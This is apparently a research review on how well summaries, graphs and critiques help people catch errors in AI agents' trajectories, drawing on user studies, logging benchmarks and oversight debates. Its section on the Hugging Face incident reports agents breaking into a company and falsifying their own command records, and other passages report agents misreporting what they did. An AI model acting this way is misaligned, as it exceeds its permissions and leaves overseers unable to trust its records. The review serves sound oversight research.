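Part of the gap is probably artificial, because the annotators had read the suggestions before they chose. But anchoring alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 56% to 10%. A failing test shows what the code gets wrong, so the critic only has to find where the agent made that mistake. Without one, it must also work out what is wrong. It would therefore make sense for reviewers to show the critic any test that the agent's work has failed.

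Privileged information can also make a critique harder for a person to check. Suppose a critic has seen the reference solution to the web shop's problem and writes that step 3 should have compared customer numbers. The comment is correct, but the reviewer hasn't seen that solution and may not know why. She could check it if it also quoted the payment record from step 2.

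## Do summaries and critiques help people find errors in an agent's work?

People miss many errors when they review an agent's work without help. Summaries of the agent's run have helped them find errors in some small experiments but not in others, and in one they made people more confident in wrong answers. Whether critiques help is still unknown, because no published experiment appears to have shown a model's critique of a trajectory to some reviewers and withheld it from others.

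### What people catch on their own

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a flaw that made the automatic checks fail; and in two, it had a flaw that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions stated that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

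One function was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing it with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the task's example might not have exposed it.

Participants fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. The rate was 75% for the refunds but 8% for a scheduling function that merged two classes if one began just as the other ended. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

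People readily spotted the flaws that made the checks fail, as one would expect when a comment told them what was wrong and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. The comment was in effect a critique that was always right, but the flaws it described were crude, such as a function that returned nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much a critique would help with subtle flaws.

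Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the silent flaw remained. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, but their average confidence on tasks with silent flaws hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent flaw and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

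Most of those who missed a flaw had checked something. Here is how all 71 cases ended:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Looked into a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the flaw | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but didn't recognise it | 5 |
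| Recognised the flaw but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the flaw | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures (the first three rows), people never produced evidence that could have revealed the flaw. A critic might help most in these cases, by identifying which requirement to test. When people did produce such evidence, they fixed the flaw in 26 of 35 cases.

Participants fixed 28% of silent flaws in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds, but their checks led them to recognise the flaw more often in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call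 the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, people reviewing agents that are usually right may miss more flaws because they rarely see the agent fail.

### Reading the ordinary record

Those participants judged short functions and had no long trajectory to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The agent displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. The team ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

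In the initial study, people used the agent for three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, these are the results:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

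The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for two side dishes. According to the agent's record, it had added three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart contained only two. The participant would have had to look at the cart to find the error, because reading the agent's description more carefully would not have revealed it.

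Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. Even with every step available, participants ended up with the wrong answer most of the time on a fairly ordinary task. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the record helped.

### Three kinds of summary

The team next tried three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order
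- a short explanation of the answer, with citations that linked phrases to screenshots
- a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, followed by the assumptions the agent had made (for instance, that the family would bring no guests to the museum)

Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as a correct judgement for some tasks.

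| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages in the first column correspond to just 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the ranking is less clear than it looks. Each kind of summary was also tested on its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers per set, and the list of requirements may have had the easier pair. People also spent longer with the list and went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra reading may have helped them as much as the list did.

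The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was false. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed that requirement as met. This was a reasonable way to test summaries, since a program summarising the record could easily make the same mistake. But a reader who trusted the list had no protection against the agent's false claims.

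### More confidence, but no more errors found

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant passages and screenshots in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight runs, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per run. GPT-5 powered the agent, but the researchers again wrote the interface's content by hand, following the agent's account.

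They reported the results as *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.64 with the ordinary record and 4.82 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so the effect is

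(4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 ≈ 0.88,

and the correction lowers it to 0.85.

| | Ordinary record | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgements | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

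The speed gain is medium-sized, but its interval includes zero, so it could be due to chance. Only the last interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary record and the new interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which people had rejected when they used the ordinary record. But 24 judgements per condition are too few to rule out a useful benefit. A study would need roughly 140 judgements of wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70%. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced any difference between the conditions, and several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

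The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer rated their confidence 5.05 on average when it was right and 3.64 when it was wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. Confidence no longer distinguished the two, and a team that rechecked only the answers people doubted would have missed many of the errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to this, since some of them were wrong.

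### Why a reasonable process persuades people

When participants in the study of the three summaries accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another said the steps seemed logical. This was the most prominent pattern in the study, and participants recognised the fewest errors with the flowchart, which emphasises the process most.

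A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct answer because a single bad step can make the answer wrong. A careful person would look up the aquarium's prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the cost of passes. The agent's answer can still be wrong if it followed those steps but guessed one of the prices.

Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of the runs with wrong ones (all invented numbers). If a reviewer sees a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is right becomes

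(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.85) ≈ 72%,

barely higher than before. If the process looks unreasonable, the chance falls to about 44%. So reading the process can be a good way to find faults even when it is a poor way to confirm that there are none.

People need to see at least some of the agent's process. Some participants found the list of requirements confusing because they couldn't tell how it related to what the agent had done, so the team linked the list to the full record in the final study. Participants then less often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

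### An experiment in which a map helped

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Its tool, Trace2Flow, uses a language model to turn the record of a finished run into a graph. Each operation is a box that the user can open to inspect its inputs and outputs, and lines between the boxes show where the data went. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged some runs using an ordinary chat display, which included the final output and a checklist of steps. For other runs, they also had the graph. They judged 7 of 23 runs correctly without the graph and 15 of 23 with it.

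| Error in the run | Correct judgements without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Didn't save non-fiction books to a separate sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Saved customer reviews that were already stored | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error showed in its shape. For the books, participants could see two branches where there should have been three. The graph helped least with the CV, where the error was a detail inside one step. This may partly explain why Microsoft's flowchart did badly, since an outline of the main actions can hide a mistake in carrying them out.

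The studies also made different comparisons. Microsoft's participants always had the full record, whereas Wu and colleagues compared the graph with a chat display that gave much less detail. Some of the graph's benefit may therefore have come from simply letting people inspect the steps.

How people used the information seems to have mattered too. Those who looked only at the output judged 1 of 10 runs correctly, while those who compared sources, such as the original request and the output, judged 17 of 23 correctly (6 of 10 without the graph and 11 of 13 with it). But participants chose how to review, so part of the difference may be that careful people both compare sources and notice errors.

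Every run in the experiment contained an error. A participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score, so the experiment can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work. Wu and colleagues had also refined Trace2Flow on the tasks they used in the study, so it might produce less accurate graphs for new tasks.

### How a critique differs from a summary

A summary describes what the agent did and leaves the reader to work out what might be wrong. A critique gives the reader an objection to check. For the web shop's bug fix, the difference might look like this:

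| Form of help | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Summary | The agent added a rule that blocks duplicate payments, and all tests pass. |
| Assumption | The agent assumed that two payments of the same amount within a minute are for the same purchase. |
| Critique | The rule ignores who is paying, although each payment record includes the customer. If two customers buy the same thing within a minute, the shop will lose a payment. |

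The summary is accurate and would not make the reviewer suspicious. The assumption gives her something to question, but she still has to think of a case where it fails. The critique describes that case, so she can test it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who failed to fix a flaw had never found such a test.

But critiques of trajectories probably carry the same risks as critiques of code, such as false alarms and anchoring. Nobody knows how the benefits and risks balance out, because the right comparison seems to be missing. A limited search could have overlooked an experiment, but the closest work it found addresses other questions:

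- *Counsel* (2026) has a language model judge single steps of an agent's run and explain each verdict in a critique. People then annotate the judge's output. This can show how good the critiques are, but not whether they improve a reviewer's judgement.
- In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the agent itself reads the critique and revises its work. Accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another. Giving the critic the full trajectory did not consistently improve the results, and it raised the cost of the critic by 29% to 43% on these benchmarks.

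An experiment on critiques would need runs whose errors are known, but people find it hard to agree on what the errors are. Qi and colleagues report that their three annotators agreed only moderately on which steps contained errors, even though they had to give evidence for each one. Their agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Planting errors, or using tasks whose results a program can check, would avoid much of this disagreement. The experiment should also include correct runs, which Wu and colleagues' study lacked, to show whether critiques lead people to reject good work.

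### How METR read the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) investigates what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 trajectories and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

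Three people could not have read all of this. Many of the trajectories were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. This used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators considered manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

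The models made the investigation possible, but their work was hard to check. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often difficult to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but many passages made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators admit they had to rely substantially on the models. They found several errors and poor judgements only after some time, and expect that others remain.

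One search was for places where agents had tampered with their own records. Some agents had worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they ran. The search found 96 instances but missed several others, including tampering by the agent that had started the main message board. The cases the investigators saw were small, obvious experiments, but they show that a reviewer can't always trust a trajectory to be an accurate account of what happened, however well a critic reads it.

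The investigators could measure some things independently, such as how complete their collection of trajectories was. They drew 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the action that produced it, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But this kind of check can't show whether the models interpreted the agents' behaviour correctly.

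In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk described a more basic weakness. The reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed the models, and he called the analysis "very credulous". Microsoft's participants made a similar mistake when they accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. This credulity could be a serious problem for critics of trajectories, because a trajectory contains the agent's justification for nearly everything it did.

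GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were "not confident we would have detected it".

Wijk and colleagues did not compare the models' analysis with a careful reading by people, so nobody knows how much the models missed or got wrong overall. Even a small comparison would take a lot of time, since a person could need more than a working week to read one of the longer trajectories.

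## Which findings carry over from code to sequences of actions?

Critiques of trajectories are most likely to work like critiques of code when the log is complete, somebody has written down what the agent was supposed to do, and a program can rerun the task. Short programs nearly meet these conditions without extra effort, but developers usually have to set them up for trajectories. Even then, some of an agent's actions can't be undone, and an error rate that hardly matters for one program adds up over a hundred steps.

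| What made critiques of short code work | What happens with trajectories | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees all the work | Weakens, because logs often leave out what the agent read or decided | Complete logs |
| A comment can quote the flaw | Weakens, because cause and effect may be many steps apart | Quoting both, or a graph of what depended on what |
| The reviewer can check a comment cheaply | Fails for claims about what caused a failure | Tests and replay |
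| The standard of correctness is fixed | Weakens for single steps and fails for open-ended tasks | Written requirements, in part |
| Rejecting the work undoes the mistake | Fails for actions with outside effects | Saved copies and delayed actions, in part |

### What the log leaves out

CriticGPT's reviewers could see the question and the whole program, but an agent's log may record only what the agent wrote and not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers can't reliably locate the error from such a log in at least 21% of the failed runs in the *Who&When* dataset. They also collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, including a coding agent, and recorded everything the agents received. A model that could search the full record correctly identified the step where the error occurred in 30% of these runs. Without the agents'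 inputs and the description of the system, it did so in 17%.

A log with few fields can be enough to show that a run failed but not where the failure began. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in simulated office workflows and gave five models different versions of each log. With the full log, the models named the step where the fault began in 34% to 97% of cases. With only the fields that fit two common logging standards, they still recognised almost every failed run but named that step at most 0.5% of the time. For the web shop, such a log might show that the agent edited the payment code and ran the tests, but not which rule it chose at step 3.

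Removing just the agents' decisions from the full log reduced accuracy to zero, partly because the test uses pairs of faulty runs that look identical without those decisions. Two of the five models named a single cause for every ambiguous log, even after being told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. A critic may therefore sound just as certain when its log can't support any answer.

Better logging solves only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues found that models located critical errors less often as runs got longer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face sometimes falsified their own records.

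### Quoting a cause and checking it

A critic can quote a step as easily as a line of code, but the quoted step may show only a symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures tended to begin early and become visible late. A critic can help by quoting the cause next to the evidence against it, as Qi and colleagues require. A graph like the ones Sun and colleagues built can also help. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes logs as records of what happened and graphs as records of what depended on what. If the agent's mistake was an omission, such as not testing with two customers, no step contains the flaw, so the critic has to quote the requirement the agent neglected.

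A critic's comment is harder to check if it makes a claim about causes. "The rule at step 3 ignores who is paying" is a claim about code that a test with two customers would settle, but "Step 3 caused the failure" is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody can establish this by reading a finished transcript, because a mistake may accompany a failure without causing it. It cites a study of 150 runs in which poor verification was also common in the successful runs. A critic that blamed every failure on poor verification would often quote a real mistake but be wrong about the cause.

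Replay provides the missing evidence, but it takes work. Canale and Soulis needed an environment that reproduced every earlier observation exactly, and still had to discard 40 of 143 candidate runs because the agents' results varied too much across repeats of the original action. Replay helped less in Chen and colleagues' study, where letting the model rerun the system raised its accuracy only from 30% to 33%. One likely reason is that a rerun can only test steps the model already suspects.

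### What counts as a mistake

An agent's individual steps have no fixed standard like a program's test suite, and researchers define errors differently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a decision as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from every path to a solution. The agent may still succeed if a later step makes up for the error.

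Chen and colleagues also consider whose job it was to catch the mistake. Suppose the web shop had a second agent responsible for checking the rule from step 3, and that agent approved it. The critical error is still step 3 under the definition in *Who&When*, but under Chen and colleagues' definition it is the approval, because the system could have recovered until then. The coding agent's developer would want to know about step 3, while the checking agent's developer would want to know about the approval. Two critics could therefore name different steps without either having misread the run.

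Written requirements remove some of this ambiguity. *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses a program rather than a model to check whether each action uses an available tool, has valid arguments and meets its stated preconditions. Every action in the web shop's run could pass such a check, because the agent's faulty rule is executable. A written requirement to accept separate payments from different customers would give the critic grounds to object, but someone has to think of that requirement first.

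### When rejecting the work is too late

A reviewer who finds a bug in a pull request can refuse to merge it. But an agent may have emailed customers or issued refunds before anyone reads its trajectory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing (such as reading a file), actions with an exact inverse (such as renaming a file), actions that one can only compensate for (such as charging a customer by mistake), and actions that one can neither reverse nor compensate for (such as publishing a password). The paper argues that a better model can't make such actions easier to reverse. Developers would have to change the tools or delay the irreversible steps.

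Saving the state before each risky action helps within the developer's own systems. *Parallax* (2026) proposes this, but concedes that it can't guarantee that effects outside those systems will be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, experimented with files, databases and browsers and found that recovery also depends on what the saved copy contains and what has changed since. For instance, if the web shop restored yesterday's payment records to remove a bad change, it would also lose today's real payments.

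Knowing which actions are reversible can at least show which ones to review before they run. Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 tools and built a guard that uses the ratings to decide when to ask for approval. In recordings of 29 successful attacks that they could trace to an action, the guard asked for approval in all 29, while a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes did so in 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The ratings have not yet been independently confirmed.

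### How false alarms add up

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and catches a critical error 70% of the time. A run of 100 sound steps then produces two false alarms on average. If the critic's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

For a short program with five passages to judge, the same error rate would give a chance of only 10%.

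In a failed run with one critical error and 99 sound steps, the share of flags that are right is

0.7 / (0.7 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 26%.

If only one run in ten contains a critical error, ten runs have 999 sound steps between them, and the share falls to

0.7 / (0.7 + 999 × 0.02) ≈ 3%.

The critic is equally good in both cases. The share falls because most of the steps it now reads come from runs with no problems to find.

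The 87% assumes independence, but the other two percentages don't. Agents' mistakes cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A critic's false alarms probably cluster too, because one misunderstanding of the task can make many sound steps look wrong. If false alarms came in groups of four, runs would still average two, but only about 39% of runs would have any.

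Errors that turn out not to matter further lower the share of flags that point to the critical error. Qi and colleagues counted 7.6 errors per failed run. At that rate, if a critic caught 70% of all errors in a 100-step run, only about 10% of its flags would point to the critical one. Most of the others would mark real errors but be of little use to someone looking for the cause of the failure.

The assumed 2% is close to what supervising models have achieved. Canale and Soulis' supervisors checked only about 17 actions per run. If their mistakes were independent, their few interventions in good runs correspond to a false alarm on roughly 0.2% to 2% of checks. Checking fewer steps also makes a false alarm in a run much less likely, even if the rate per check stays the same. At 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm over 17 checks is 29%.

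### Choosing runs before choosing steps

A team can also reduce false alarms by first selecting which runs the critic reads. Suppose ten of 100 runs contain a critical error, and a first check selects nine of those ten and nine of the other 90. The critic then reads only 18 runs. The team could also have the critic rank its flags, then check only the top flag in each run. Suppose that when the critic flags the critical error, it ranks that flag first 80% of the time. These numbers are also invented.

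| What the reviewer checks | Flags to check | Critical errors found (out of 10) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag in every run | 207 | 7.0 | 3% |
| The top flag in every run | 88 | 5.6 | 6% |
| Every flag in the selected runs | 42 | 6.3 | 15% |
| The top flag in the selected runs | 16 | 5.0 | 31% |

Selecting runs first removes most false alarms and loses few real errors. Ranking alone helps less because nearly every sound run still has a top-ranked flag. Only the last row exceeds the 27% at which a comment was worthwhile in the earlier example of a serious bug, but it misses half the critical errors.

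Current methods may not select runs this well. *CatchBench* (2026) measures how often a method ranks a failing run above a successful one. On 660 runs, one method did this about 81% of the time after reading a quarter of each run, and 82% after reading all of it. The invented check would score about 90%. A method at 81% might select 73% of the bad runs and 27% of the good ones. If the reviewer checked them all, only about 7% of the flags would be right. But the score after a quarter of each run suggests that a team could pick out doubtful runs long before they finish.

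It may be useful to rank flags by how many models agree on them. In Canale and Soulis' test, diagnoses that named the step other models chose most often raised the agent's success rate by 48 points, compared with 31 for other diagnoses. Some of the difference may be because models agree more on easy failures.

### Before or after the action

A critique written after the run can use the outcome, such as a failed test, and take as long as it needs. It can help a person decide whether to accept the work, or a developer decide what to train the agent on next. A critique written before an irreversible action has to predict the action's consequences while the agent waits.

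Better checks may take longer. Of the five supervisor models Canale and Soulis tested, the best two wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens per check, while the weakest wrote about 1,000. At 8,700 tokens each, 17 checks would take almost 150,000 tokens. Five models are too few to show that the extra reasoning caused the better results.

Even an accurate warning can make an agent do worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. It ranked failing steps above successful ones about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On questions that required combining several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. Another agent's rate stayed the same with the best form of intervention.

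The change in the success rate is

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *p* was 89%, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. If only 40% of runs had been going to fail, the same values of *r* and *d* would give a loss of 29 points. A team can estimate all three rates on a small sample before it lets a critic interrupt real work.

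In Canale and Soulis's study, by contrast, supervisors' mistaken interventions left success on good runs almost unchanged. This may be because the supervisors gave agents a specific replacement action, while Vasudev and colleagues' critic gave only a general warning or a second try. If so, critiques that identify what is wrong would be more useful, but the agents and tasks also differed, and neither study compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

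Vasudev and colleagues conclude that choosing among finished runs is often better than interrupting them. This works for code in a test environment, where a team can discard the runs it doesn't want, but not for an agent that sends real refunds.

For actions that can't wait, a developer has to decide how binding the critic's judgement should be. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) distinguishes a prediction tool that the agent may consult or ignore from a guard that blocks risky actions until the agent revises them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature added to OpenAI's Codex in April 2026 that lets a second agent, instead of a person, decide whether to approve most such actions.

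### Is checking easier than doing?

OpenAI's code review team thinks checking a change is often easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change can take a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong may take only a well-chosen suspicion and a test. The web shop's agent worked for half an hour, and a test with two customers would refute its fix in moments. The argument applies to a trajectory whenever one result can refute what the agent claims. It gives less support for approving a run, because a checker that finds nothing wrong may have looked for the wrong problems.

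Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about the person who receives the results. They argue that current agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, and that people who delegate a task gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which is the original problem with RLHF, but with tired users instead of raters.

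Both groups see lightweight automatic checks as part of the solution. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for properties that don't require judgement, which would leave people fewer things to approve. The groups differ more on how much review should slow people down. OpenAI wants a quick, quiet reviewer that people won't bypass. Mitchell and colleagues want deliberate pauses, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, though they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The two aims are compatible if the pauses come only before the few actions that nobody can undo.

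Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong or anchor the reader, and that no interface prevents fatigue after hours of approvals. They therefore propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Their reply also applies to critiques, which are a kind of explanation. However, much of their evidence comes from other kinds of AI use, and they don't test their remedies on people reviewing trajectories.

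Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that even an attentive person can check research well enough. They consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. Some of the work, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria. Deciding what the experiment shows about a future system lacks clear criteria, and people may misjudge such questions in consistent ways. Agents that learn from human approval would then make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

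Their doubts extend to methods that split a hard judgement into easier parts, such as recursive reward modelling, which the first critique experiments were meant to support. Some parts still require the same kind of judgement, and the uncertainties of the parts are related. In an invented example, ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, so the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is at least 10%. Similarly, if a critic misunderstands the task and then approves 100 steps, all 100 approvals depend on that one misunderstanding.

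OpenAI's argument still holds for the parts of research that a simple check can refute, such as the apparent gain from leaked validation data in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is useful if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they object that nobody knows how often this is true for the judgements that matter most. Later work can correct mistakes in other judgements, but a mistake in one of these could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

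They also doubt that better conditions for reviewers would be enough, because human judgement has limits even when people are alert. But if Mitchell and colleagues are right, a method that relies on human judges for the easier parts will work less well when those judges are tired or out of practice.

Both papers suggest planting errors to test how well review works. Mitchell and colleagues would hide known mistakes in agents' output and see whether the reviewer notices, though they warn that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably, to measure whether an oversight method improves the non-experts' verdicts. Such tests could show whether critiques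 help with research as well as with code, but they can't cover mistakes that experts would also miss.
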